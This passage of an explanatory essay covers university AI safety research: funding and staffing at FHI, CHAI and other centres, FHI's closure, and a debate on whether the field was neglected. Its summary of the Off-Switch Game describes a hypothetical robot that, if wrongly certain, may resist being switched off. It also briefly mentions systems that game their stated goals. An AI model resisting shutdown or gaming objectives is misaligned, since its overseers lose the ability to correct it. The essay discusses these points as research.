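| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | – | About three research staff on AI |
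| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | 2016 | $5.6 million over five years | 9 faculty investigators and about 30 students and postdocs in 2020 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 2016 | £10 million | 25 in a 2025 list, perhaps a quarter of it relevant |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 2018 | – | 20 in a 2025 list |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | 2019 | $55 million over five years | About ten relevant researchers in 2022 |

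### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur. Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, recalls in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that money was short and that staff sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay the bills. The European Union funded work on the ethics of human enhancement. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI to study whether insurers were all relying on the same imperfect models of catastrophes.

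Open Philanthropy granted the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The two grants totalled more than three times what the Oxford Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given FHI up to 2016. The 2018 grant was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. FHI also won a €2 million public grant from the European Research Council for work on decisions under extreme uncertainty.

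FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. Allan Dafoe's Governance of AI Program, which began in 2017, became its largest team. FHI researchers helped write a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and surveyed AI experts about when machines might match people. They also proposed a "windfall clause", under which a company that made enormous profits from AI would share them widely. On the technical side, they studied how to build agents that people can safely interrupt. In 2019 Eric Drexler argued that companies could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from many specialised services, with less need for the goal-directed agents that worried Bostrom.

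FHI rarely used the university's power to offer permanent posts. Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI hired people for two or three years and offered about 30% of them an extension. From 2018 it funded doctoral students elsewhere in Oxford whose work fitted its own. Many of its researchers moved to DeepMind, OpenAI and other organisations, and the governance team left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

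### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

CHAI was closer to an ordinary university research group, with professors supervising doctoral students. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes a launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years. The foundation expected a centre to help curious researchers learn about safety and to establish the subject within machine learning. It also thought Stuart Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of his seniority. It gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the foundation's technical advisers.

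The grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually $7 million a year. His existing money included $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from the US military research agency DARPA, but he had committed most of it. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy did not wait for the result, because competition for those grants was intense.

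Public money remained a small part of CHAI's support. The centre held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, according to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023). Good Ventures records that Open Philanthropy added $200,000 for students and postdocs in 2019 (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*) and about $12 million over five years in 2021 (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*). EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's total by June 2022 at over $17.1 million, compared with less than $1 million from two smaller effective altruism funds. CHAI therefore depended on Open Philanthropy about as heavily as the non-profits did.

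A member of CHAI estimated that its Berkeley branch had the equivalent of 8 to 11 full-time researchers working on alignment in 2018. *Progress Report 2020* (Russell, 2020) lists 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers as of September 2020, about 25 of them doctoral students. The 2020 figures include branches at Cornell and Michigan, and many of the professors also ran other research.

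CHAI's central idea was that a machine should try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are. Its researchers formalised this as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a goal but only the person knows what it is. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2017) they used this to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. Suppose the robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which the robot does not know. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible, and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also propose the action and let the person decide. If the person knows U and allows the action only when U is positive, waiting is worth

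E[max(U, 0)],

which is never less than E[U] or 0. If the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.

The robot gains from waiting only if it is uncertain whether the action is good, so a robot that is wrongly certain may resist being switched off. Russell acknowledges this and calls the result only a partial solution.

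CHAI's most lasting contribution may have been its graduates. Russell's two progress reports give the next jobs of eight former students. Four became professors, at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, and one stayed at Berkeley as a postdoc. Two joined DeepMind, and Adam Gleave went to FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Four of the eight were on a list of former students Russell thought especially likely to make a large contribution, so the average graduate probably did less well.

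A professor can train new doctoral students for decades, which a camp or a short fellowship cannot do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on the off-switch paper as a student, went to MIT. The 2025 headcount of the field listed ten full-time equivalents in his group there, the same number as at CHAI, though the CHAI figure was probably too low.

### Cambridge, Montreal and Georgetown

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk studies many dangers besides AI. Its founding executive director was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator, and Sandberg describes the centre and FHI as sibling institutes. Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre worked with FHI on the report on malicious uses of AI and led the design of a game in which players explore how an AI race might unfold. The Leverhulme Centre, which the Leverhulme Trust funded for ten years, covers ethics and the humanities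 as well as the risks of advanced AI. Russell's funding in 2016 included $1.5 million over ten years from the same trust.

Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, Mila, was already one of the world's leading centres for deep learning. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant for safety research there therefore aimed to interest established researchers in the subject rather than create a new centre. David Krueger, a doctoral student at Mila, and Andrew Critch of CHAI wrote a 2020 report that related 29 areas of AI research to existential risk. They argued that AI could threaten humanity's survival before it became superintelligent, and that researchers had neglected the dangers of many AI systems interacting.

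According to Timelines Wiki, CSET began with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, about ten times CHAI's launch grant. It analyses technology and security for policymakers, and its researchers produced some of the data on AI publishing and hiring that people now use to compare safety with capabilities. But much of its work concerns national security more generally, so its grant is a poor measure of how much universities spent on existential risk from AI.

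### Berkeley and Stanford compared

CHAI and the Stanford Center for AI Safety used different approaches to interest computer scientists in safety. CHAI was open about its concern with existential risk, hoping to make the subject respectable. Stanford's centre worked on topics such as verification and robustness without mentioning advanced AI. An engineer who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could join Stanford's work without hesitation, but would have had less reason to take up problems that arise only in very capable systems.

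Most of the evidence for the Berkeley approach comes from CHAI itself. Attendance at its yearly workshop rose from 30 in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the meeting was online. Slightly over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work. However, CHAI invited people recommended by earlier participants, and most already had a strong interest in existential risk. Many of those who changed their work were probably already researchers in the field.

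Individual careers are better evidence that CHAI changed what academics studied. Rohin Shah was a doctoral student in programming languages before he switched to AI safety and joined CHAI in 2017. Jaime Fisac became interested in it through a course Russell taught in 2016, then worked on assistance games and became a professor at Princeton. Berkeley's AI admissions committee noticed more applicants naming CHAI in their statements, and a record six new doctoral students joined the centre in autumn 2020.

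A useful measure of the Stanford centre's contribution would be how many of its researchers would have studied something else without the centre. The 20 full-time equivalents in the 2025 list do not show this, because people who already worked on verification could join without changing their research. Open Philanthropy had the same worry about academics who relabelled their work to win Future of Life Institute grants.

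The two centres also had more in common than their public aims suggest. Dorsa Sadigh, who became co-director of Stanford's centre, had worked with CHAI as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Russell considered 33 of the 44 papers she had written since July 2016 directly related to CHAI's goals, including work on driverless cars and on robots that help disabled people. CHAI therefore counted a lot of research as its own kind of work even though Stanford could present it without mentioning advanced AI.

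CHAI probably brought more people than Stanford into the part of the field concerned with existential risk, since it has examples of people who changed direction. Stanford may have given more academics a reason to call their work AI safety, which would make its influence larger if the field is defined broadly by topic. But adopting the label is weaker evidence that anyone did different research.

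### Supervisors, rigour and legitimacy

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the field relied too much on independent researchers and needed the mentoring that universities provide. Its author admits that academia is slow, bureaucratic and preoccupied with credentials, but says it is also how the rest of the world tells "knowledge from quackery". The author also thinks writing papers forces researchers to turn vague worries into problems they can solve.

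CHAI's work on cooperation between computer programs is a good example of rigour. Researchers at MIRI had conjectured that two programs able to inspect each other could cooperate even with limited computing power. The difficulty is that each program will cooperate only if it knows that the other will, which leads to an endless regress. Critch began working on a proof at MIRI and took it through peer review at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. Russell says the idea had been hard to formalise to the standard that peer review required. Critch's work also shows that a university could support the abstract theory that MIRI cared about, as well as experiments on existing systems.

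The centres' contribution to the field's legitimacy is harder to measure. CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective AI conferences because Russell did not want its ideas to stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". He also described the risks and CHAI's proposed remedy in the 2020 edition of his textbook, which almost 1,500 universities used. Russell believed CHAI's papers had helped make safety a respectable subject.

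Krueger, however, told Transformer in 2025 that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". In 2020 fewer than 1% of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences concerned the safety of advanced AI. CHAI may have made it easier for some academics to take the subject seriously, but it had not yet persuaded mainstream researchers.

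Professors can also publish unflattering results without an AI company's approval, an advantage that became more important as the companies grew. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff reviewed the company's research papers and mostly worried about appearances. Researchers who expected trouble getting permission to publish avoided some projects. Professors who use a company's models, however, may still depend on it for access.

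### Publishing and the core problems

Critics of universities think academic incentives lead people to work on the wrong problems. One commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* wrote that researchers who need publications "focus on what you can do with current ML systems" and choose parts of the problem they can finish quickly. The commenter wanted a few exceptional people to work on "understanding the core difficulties" instead. Another participant agreed that graduate students probably get better mentoring in universities, but expected most of them to use it on irrelevant problems.

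A Dutch doctoral student's forum post, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, led to a similar debate in 2023. One commenter said that serious AI conferences usually expect a paper either to show that something works or to use theory to explain something already known. "Both PhD students and their advisors want to publish things in established venues", the commenter wrote, so they would favour near-term work. They could study how to stop a chatbot from giving bomb-making instructions, but the commenter could not imagine how anyone would publish enough for a doctorate on aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humanity.

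Hadfield-Menell's career shows that a doctorate on a central safety problem was possible by 2020. His doctoral research dealt with machines that do not know what people want, and he published it at leading conferences. Russell believed that Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk about misalignment. But Russell was one of his advisers, and a student whose supervisor cared less about the subject might have found such a doctorate much harder. The assistance game with one person and one robot is also far simpler than a system that must serve everyone.

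Defenders of universities replied that breakthroughs come from understanding a problem in detail, which vague discussion rarely provides. One participant suggested that the safety community define problems and academics solve them. The example was ImageNet, a public image-recognition contest with a clear target, which a university group won in 2012 with its neural network AlexNet. Sceptics answered that nobody yet understood alignment well enough to set such a target. They added that academics could solve an oversimplified version of the problem and make the real one look easy.

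The participants also disagreed about which kind of institution had the better record. One pointed out that Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had done much of the work in mechanistic interpretability, even though it was the kind of fairly well-defined problem that universities were supposed to be good at. Another replied that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions. Both claims are correct, but SHAP and LIME only estimate which parts of an input mattered and do not attempt the fuller causal account that Olah's team wanted.

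Peer review can push researchers towards easier problems, but those who avoid it can waste time on problems that somebody has already solved. Specialists in language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability sometimes reinvented existing methods because they did not follow the academic literature. Krueger reported that when he asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual places, their reasons included not knowing how to write machine-learning papers and already working with everyone they wanted to reach.

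Whether the incentives do more harm than good probably depends on the project. One participant in the first debate proposed choosing a university, a company or a non-profit case by case, and the post's author agreed. That participant was much more sceptical about endowing a professorship in AI safety, because a foundation can judge the proposal when it funds a particular professor's project, but a university with an endowed post might continue its existing research and "shoehorn the words" into its press releases.

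### How FHI closed

FHI gave less and less weight to ordinary academic incentives as it found funders who shared its aims, and this contributed to its conflict with Oxford. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the Faculty of Philosophy valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world." FHI also became larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

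FHI's staff found Oxford's procedures exhausting. They invented a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and work with companies and non-profits, but he thought the faculty was used to filling the same teaching posts for decades.

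In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Most of FHI's researchers were on two- or three-year contracts, so it began to shrink almost at once, while an institute with permanent professors could have survived a few years without recruiting. By June 2022 FHI was back to the number of staff it had in 2017. Much of the £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy remained unspent, partly because FHI could not hire.

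The freeze also limited what the remaining staff could do. Jan Kulveit, who had led an FHI project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, was offered a grant to expand it. Accepting the grant through Oxford and using it to hire outside software engineers was too difficult, so the project never expanded.

FHI's former staff blamed the university, but some also blamed FHI, though they valued it. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that during his time there "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." Some complaints were small, such as staff using Gmail instead of the university's email system or travelling without a risk assessment. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with Oxford. Sandberg described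 a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" but admitted that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics".

The relationship deteriorated further in January 2023, when Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Senior staff meanwhile looked for ways to save FHI, including leaving Oxford, joining one of its colleges or moving to the physics department. Many did not want to lose their connection with the university, and none of the plans succeeded.

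Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said it closed the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it, and told him the email had played no part. The university's public statement was vague and the faculty's chair declined an interview, so the fullest accounts of the dispute come from FHI's side. Ough's magazine, Asterisk, also receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor.

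Oxford controlled FHI's contracts and its right to accept money, so a rich donor could not protect it from the university. When FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, the request was badly received. Other groups were less exposed. The governance team had already left Oxford and continued as a non-profit, while CHAI's leaders were professors in Berkeley's own departments. The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same Oxford faculty as FHI but produced more conventional academic work, outlasted it. An unusual centre could therefore survive at Oxford, but one with short contracts and few allies in its faculty had little protection once the relationship broke down.

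### University safety research by 2026

Universities still do a substantial part of the field's technical research. In the 2025 headcount, professors' groups and university centres made up about 126 of the 620 full-time equivalents, or a fifth. The true share was probably higher, because the count missed many academics. CHAI's students published 32 papers in the year to April 2023, and its researchers helped show that a simple strategy could beat Go programs that normally play far better than any human.

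Safety has also become popular with students. Saphra called it a "super, super hot topic" in traditional computer science departments. Most safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences in 2026 had no visible tie to the field's own organisations or funders. Many of their authors presumably work at universities, though others work at companies. This fits the Dutch student's prediction that academics would enter the field in large numbers, but a count of papers cannot show whether they work on the problems the critics considered most important.

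University researchers also struggle to get access to the most advanced systems. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers believe they have to join a company to study the best models, although some company employees say their own access is little better than an academic's. Gleave said that university computer science is not set up to provide the computing power and engineering teams needed to train such models. US government agencies have funded little alignment research, so many academics in the field still rely on the same donors as its non-profits. Bengio, who had built Mila into one of the largest university centres for deep learning, set up a safety organisation, LawZero, as a non-profit in 2025.

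## Was the field as neglected as its members said?

People in AI safety often told newcomers that hardly anyone was working on the problem. In 2016 Bostrom said that any one of the large companies he passed on the highway, where staff might be designing a publicity campaign for a razor blade, had more resources than humanity was spending on AI safety.

Such comparisons support what effective altruists call the neglectedness argument. Each extra person who starts working on a problem usually adds less than the one before. Few people work on AI risk, so an extra person will achieve more there than on an equally important problem that many people already work on.

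Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, had found this argument persuasive. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, he challenged the claim that few people work on the problem, because the usual headcounts left out academics whose research might help unintentionally.

### The value of one more person

80,000 Hours turned the argument into a scoring system for comparing problems. In a revision of the system, 80,000 Hours (2017) defined a problem's solvability as the percentage of it that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. If each doubling solves the same share s, then progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people R:

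P(R) = s × log₂ R + constant.

If each doubling of the number of researchers solves a share s of the problem, adding one person to R researchers solves a further s × log₂(1 + 1/R) of it, which is close to 1.44 × s/R. The value of an extra person is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the number already there. Suppose s is 10%. With 80 technical researchers, the middle of the range for 2020, one more would solve about 0.18% of the problem. If there were really 160, one more would solve half as much, about 0.09%.

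Cotton-Barratt argued that when a problem's difficulty is unknown, the expected benefits of working on it should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. Suppose a problem might need anything from 10 to 100,000 years of one person's work, and every doubling of effort within that range is equally likely to be the one that solves it. The range contains about 13 doublings, so each has about a 7.5% chance of solving the problem. But the first doubling requires 10 more years of work, while the last requires 50,000 more.

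A moderate error in the headcount makes little difference to a comparison between causes. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses a scale on which two extra points mean that work on a problem is ten times as effective, so halving the value of an extra person lowers a problem's score by only 0.6 of a point. The gaps between causes can be far larger. The world spent about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming, which made factory farming over 1,000 times more neglected and put it at least six points ahead for neglectedness.

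Hilton raised his 2022 headcount from 300 people to 400 but did not think the change would affect many decisions. By the formula, it lowers the value of one more person by only a quarter. Whether to include academics matters more. When Hilton adapted Leech's method, his 90% confidence interval for technical safety ran from 125 to 1,848 full-time equivalents. One more researcher would be worth about 15 times as much at the bottom of that interval as at the top.

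### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

Leech separated direct effort, by people trying to make advanced AI safe, from indirect effort, by people whose work might help anyway. He counted FHI, MIRI, the laboratories' safety teams and independent researchers as direct. Perhaps a third of their work took place at universities, and he excluded that third from his academic total to avoid counting it twice.

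His argument depends on what he called the mid-term safety hypothesis, that at least some safety work on current systems will carry over to aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI). A weaker version is that such work will probably help in some way, as Victoria Krakovna's list of systems that achieved their stated goals in unintended ways had helped him talk to sceptical specialists. He thought transparency research was the clearest case of overlap. Many academics worked on it for their own reasons, and it was central to six of the 11 proposals for aligning AGI in a recent survey.

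To estimate the relevant share of academic AI research, SR, he used this formula:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

- *C* is the share of AI work that is on capabilities.
- *S* is the share that is on short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
- *CS* is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- *SL* is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

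The first product covers capabilities research that also makes existing systems safer in a way that will still matter for advanced AI. The second covers short-term safety research that will still matter.

The values in this example are illustrative, not Leech's. With 90,000 academics (within his range of 84,000 to 103,000), C = 0.9, S = 0.02, and CS and SL both 0.05, SR is 0.00225 + 0.001, or 0.325%, which gives about 290 people.

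Leech assumed that adjacent academic work was 80% less effective per unit than explicit work on AGI, which makes the 290 equivalent to about 58 researchers explicitly trying to solve the problem. The table shows how other discounts would change the value of adding one explicit researcher to an existing 80.

| Discount on adjacent work | Equivalent in explicit researchers | Total with the 80 explicit researchers | Value of one more, compared with ignoring academics |
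|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 263 | 343 | 23% |
| 80% | 58 | 138 | 58% |
| 98% | 6 | 86 | 93% |

A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* was unsure how much less useful research becomes when the researcher has never heard of existential risk from AI. He thought the loss might be only 10%, but 98% would not have greatly surprised him. Counting academics hardly weakens the argument that the field was neglected if the loss is 98%, but it removes more than three-quarters of an extra researcher's apparent value if the loss is 10%.

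The overlap terms matter just as much. In the example, about 200 of the 290 people come from capabilities research, because there is so much of it. If 1% of that research overlapped with short-term safety instead of 5%, the total would fall to about 130 before any discount. SL multiplies both parts of the formula, so if work on existing systems did nothing for advanced AI, the academic contribution would be zero however many academics there were. Leech accepted this, and although he was confident that the academic contribution was notable, he had little confidence in his particular estimates.

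He also left out several things that would have raised the total, including research in companies, academic work outside computer science, and universities' advantages in senior staff, influence on policy and access to government money.

As a rough check, he looked for academic work that had already helped and listed nine examples. They included AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent published in 2000, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants from their behavior. Another was adversarial training, which safety researchers later used in a proposal to have AI systems debate each other before a human judge.

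### Can unfocused research solve the core problems?

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave about 30% weight to Leech being roughly right about the two groups' contributions. He thought it more likely that the discount should be much larger, because alignment probably needs focused attention and people pursuing other goals probably won't help much with some of its core problems. He credited explicit safety work with about 70% of the total value. He also noted that Leech had found nine academic contributions over two decades, but had named two pieces of explicit safety work from 2019 alone that seemed more important.

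Leech replied that he had not searched systematically and that the nine were examples he had come across. He agreed that weighting work by its value would be better than counting heads, and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field's contributions that way. He thought he and Shlegeris might disagree about how far general skill in AI research carries over to alignment. He had assumed much of it does, while Shlegeris thought most academics doing safety research had supervisors with little of use to say about long-term alignment.

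The two positions are closer than they seem. If explicit work provides 70% of the value, as Shlegeris estimates, and there are 80 explicit researchers, then adjacent work is worth as much as about 34 more. Spread over the 290 academics in the example, that is a discount of about 88%, compared with Leech's 80%. One more explicit researcher would be worth 70% of what the usual headcount suggests on Shlegeris's figure and 58% on Leech's. Other values for the overlap terms would widen the gap, but even on Shlegeris's figure the usual count leaves out 30% of the useful work.

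Other commenters gave reasons to discount particular kinds of academic work. One pointed out that formal verification checks a program against a specification, and nobody has one for "doesn't manipulate us". The commenter thought safety researchers would have to supply it before verification could help much. Another, who was installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics, judged that more than 90% of research on explaining models did little to reveal how they work and mostly aimed to make users trust them, often without checking whether the trust was justified.

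The same person thought robustness was not neglected at all. The radiology models often failed on unfamiliar images, so the clinics' suppliers had to build more models to detect outliers and check that each scan showed the right body part. Every major company using machine learning had similar problems and a commercial reason to solve them. A single headcount for the field does not show how neglect varied between topics. On this account, a newcomer would have added little to robustness research but a lot to the few attempts to explain what happens inside a neural network.

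Leech's formula also counts only benefits. As another commenter pointed out, almost all explicit safety work advances safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream research seems either neutral or better for capabilities. This is a serious problem because most of the academic help in the worked example comes from capabilities research. An academic whose work makes AI systems slightly safer but brings dangerous ones much closer should not count as a fraction of a safety researcher. Leech's estimate is therefore a better measure of how much useful research existed than of how well safety was keeping up with capabilities.

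The commenter who suggested the 98% discount concluded that universities would be a good place to look for recruits, even if their existing research helped very little. If motive matters that much, an academic who starts working on the problem deliberately could become up to 50 times as useful.

### Do returns always diminish?

The calculations so far assume that academics and explicit safety researchers can replace one another. In reply to Leech, one commenter pointed out that this is true of only some parts of the problem. If two methods for supervising an AI system do the same job, progress on one makes the other less necessary. But a system probably needs both the right goals and reliable behavior in unfamiliar conditions, so success at one is of little use without the other.

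Suppose success requires solving both robustness and alignment, and the chances of solving each are independent. If academics raise the chance of solving robustness from 50% to 80%, then anything that raises the chance of solving alignment becomes 60% more valuable. Academic work on robustness would then be a reason to join the explicit field. Leech agreed that direct work was still necessary.

*Against neglectedness* makes the related criticism that 80,000 Hours' approach is unsuitable for causes where progress does little good until all the pieces are put together at the end. Alignment could be such a cause, because a method that almost controls a superintelligent system might be no more useful than having no method.

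Cotton-Barratt's reasoning partly answers this. Even if only a complete solution has value, the expected benefit still grows with the logarithm of effort as long as nobody knows how much effort the solution needs. This reasoning fails if there is good reason to think the problem needs a large effort. A reader of Hilton's estimate asked whether 80,000 Hours would like to see 500 people or 500,000 working on the problem. In a 2025 reply, McAleese suggested a minimum of a few thousand full-time equivalents, based on what similar problems had needed in the past. If he is right, the first hundred researchers could not have solved the problem alone, and much of their value lay in making it easier for others to join.

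### Comparing AI safety with other causes

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted Leech's main point but noted that almost every cause benefits from research done for other reasons. Counting this indirect effort makes AI safety look worse than another cause only if AI safety receives proportionally more of it. Shah agreed that AI safety was literally less neglected than people claimed, but was not sure this mattered. He thought it would be odd to cite the huge academic field that studies animals as evidence that animal welfare is not neglected.

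Todd added that the correction is largest for causes that look very small. Suppose two causes each receive indirect help worth 60 people. Counting that help lowers the value of an extra person by 38% if 100 people work on the cause directly, but by less than 1% if 10,000 do. Todd therefore thought the correction probably made AI safety look less neglected compared with climate change, but perhaps not compared with global priorities research, another tiny field, which studies how to do the most good.

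80,000 Hours usually counted only direct effort and tried to allow for indirect effort when it scored solvability. In its example, few people study how to prevent ageing itself, but the much larger field of biomedical research has probably produced most of the progress. Doubling the number of people who work directly on ageing would therefore speed up progress less than the small size of that group suggests.

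The same correction applies to AI safety. With 80 explicit researchers and indirect work worth 58 more, doubling the explicit group raises total effort from 138 to 218, about two-thirds of a true doubling. A problem that yields 10% per true doubling should therefore get a solvability score of about 6.6%. This gives nearly the same answer as counting the academics directly. But combining the low headcount with a solvability score that ignores academics overstates the value of joining.

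Leech conceded that the ranking of causes would stay the same if indirect effort were spread evenly. He still thought the absolute level mattered, because safety researchers needed to know, in his words, "is a giant wave of thousands of smart people going to come?"

The wider argument also has critics. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that, even with diminishing returns, an extra dollar does not necessarily do more good in the more neglected cause. It may do more good in a crowded cause if returns fall slowly there and quickly in the neglected one.

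*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* offers a partial defence. Under logarithmic returns, if one problem has a 10% chance of being solved with each doubling of resources, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance. Few solvable problems are that intractable. A difference in tractability is therefore unlikely to cancel out a 1,000-fold difference in neglectedness, but it could easily cancel out a twofold or threefold one. This defence assumes logarithmic returns, which the critics question.

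A cause can also deserve more people without being the most neglected. In the forum discussion *Is AI safety still neglected*, one participant reasoned that if AI safety is ten times as large a problem as the risk from engineered diseases, and returns are logarithmic, it should have ten times the resources. Under those assumptions, the value of an extra person is proportional to the size of the problem divided by the number of people already working on it, so an extra person is equally valuable in either cause only when AI safety has ten times as many people. The participant estimated that fewer than 200 people were thinking about AI safety full-time and fewer than 50 were doing promising work on existential risk.

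### People who would join later

Shah agreed most strongly with Leech about the future. His earlier argument that people outside effective altruism would do safety work was about work they had not yet done. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he very roughly estimated a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe of this kind even without extra intervention from people then focused on the long-term future. But he thought industry might take up the problem while academia never did.

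In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) concluded that early researchers are not replaceable, even if many people will join later, because nobody knows when a risk will arrive. If it arrives soon, only the small amount of early work will have been done, whereas if it arrives late, that work will be a small part of a large total. Other things being equal, Cotton-Barratt therefore preferred early work and work on risks that might come early. Leech advised against climbing the academic ladder if very little time was left, but thought that even critics of universities should expect a lot from them if there was a century to go.

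Leech predicted that academia would do more safety research and might eventually far exceed the explicit field's output. He expected this because prominent researchers had endorsed the subject, junior academics were more sympathetic to it than senior ones, and companies would have stronger financial reasons to solve safety problems as their systems improved.

The growth he predicted has happened, at least in published papers. Safety's share of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences rose more than tenfold between 2020 and 2026, mostly through authors with no visible tie to the field's organisations or funders. It is less clear that academia has dwarfed the explicit field, because some of those papers came from companies and many of their authors probably work on safety only occasionally. In McAleese's 2025 list, universities had only about a fifth of the full-time technical researchers,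 though the list missed many academics.

Shah's view that industry might lead also has support. Transformer reports that AI companies, along with non-profits that are better funded and faster than universities, do a growing share of the work to make models safe. Leech had already accepted, in response to comments on his post, that industry would be the bigger player in safety, as it was in capabilities. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, however, forecast in 2023 that safety research would grow faster in universities than in companies. Counts of papers cannot settle the question, because companies do not publish everything.

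Leech was right that companies would pay for some alignment work. He cited Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, who had imagined a cleaning robot trained only to minimise dust. It might throw away dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to reach the dust inside, so nobody would buy one until its makers found a better way to give it goals. OpenAI had a similar commercial reason to use human feedback to make its language models follow instructions. But Leech also worried that methods good enough for weak systems might help companies build stronger ones that the same methods could not control, and sales of a useful product do not show that he was wrong about this.

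He did not think his estimate changed the case for working on AI safety. He wrote that even with the academics included, the field was extremely small compared with the investment in capabilities. This remains true, although the gap has narrowed since 2020.

Growth in the explicit field has since weakened the neglectedness argument more than Leech's academics did. By the logarithmic rule, going from 80 technical researchers to the 600 that McAleese counted in 2025 would cut the value of an extra researcher by 87%, compared with 42% from including the academics in the worked example. McAleese's later count used a broader definition, so the true fall was probably smaller. The rule also applies only if the size and urgency of the problem stay the same. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is much closer than it seemed in 2020 could reasonably value an extra researcher more than before.
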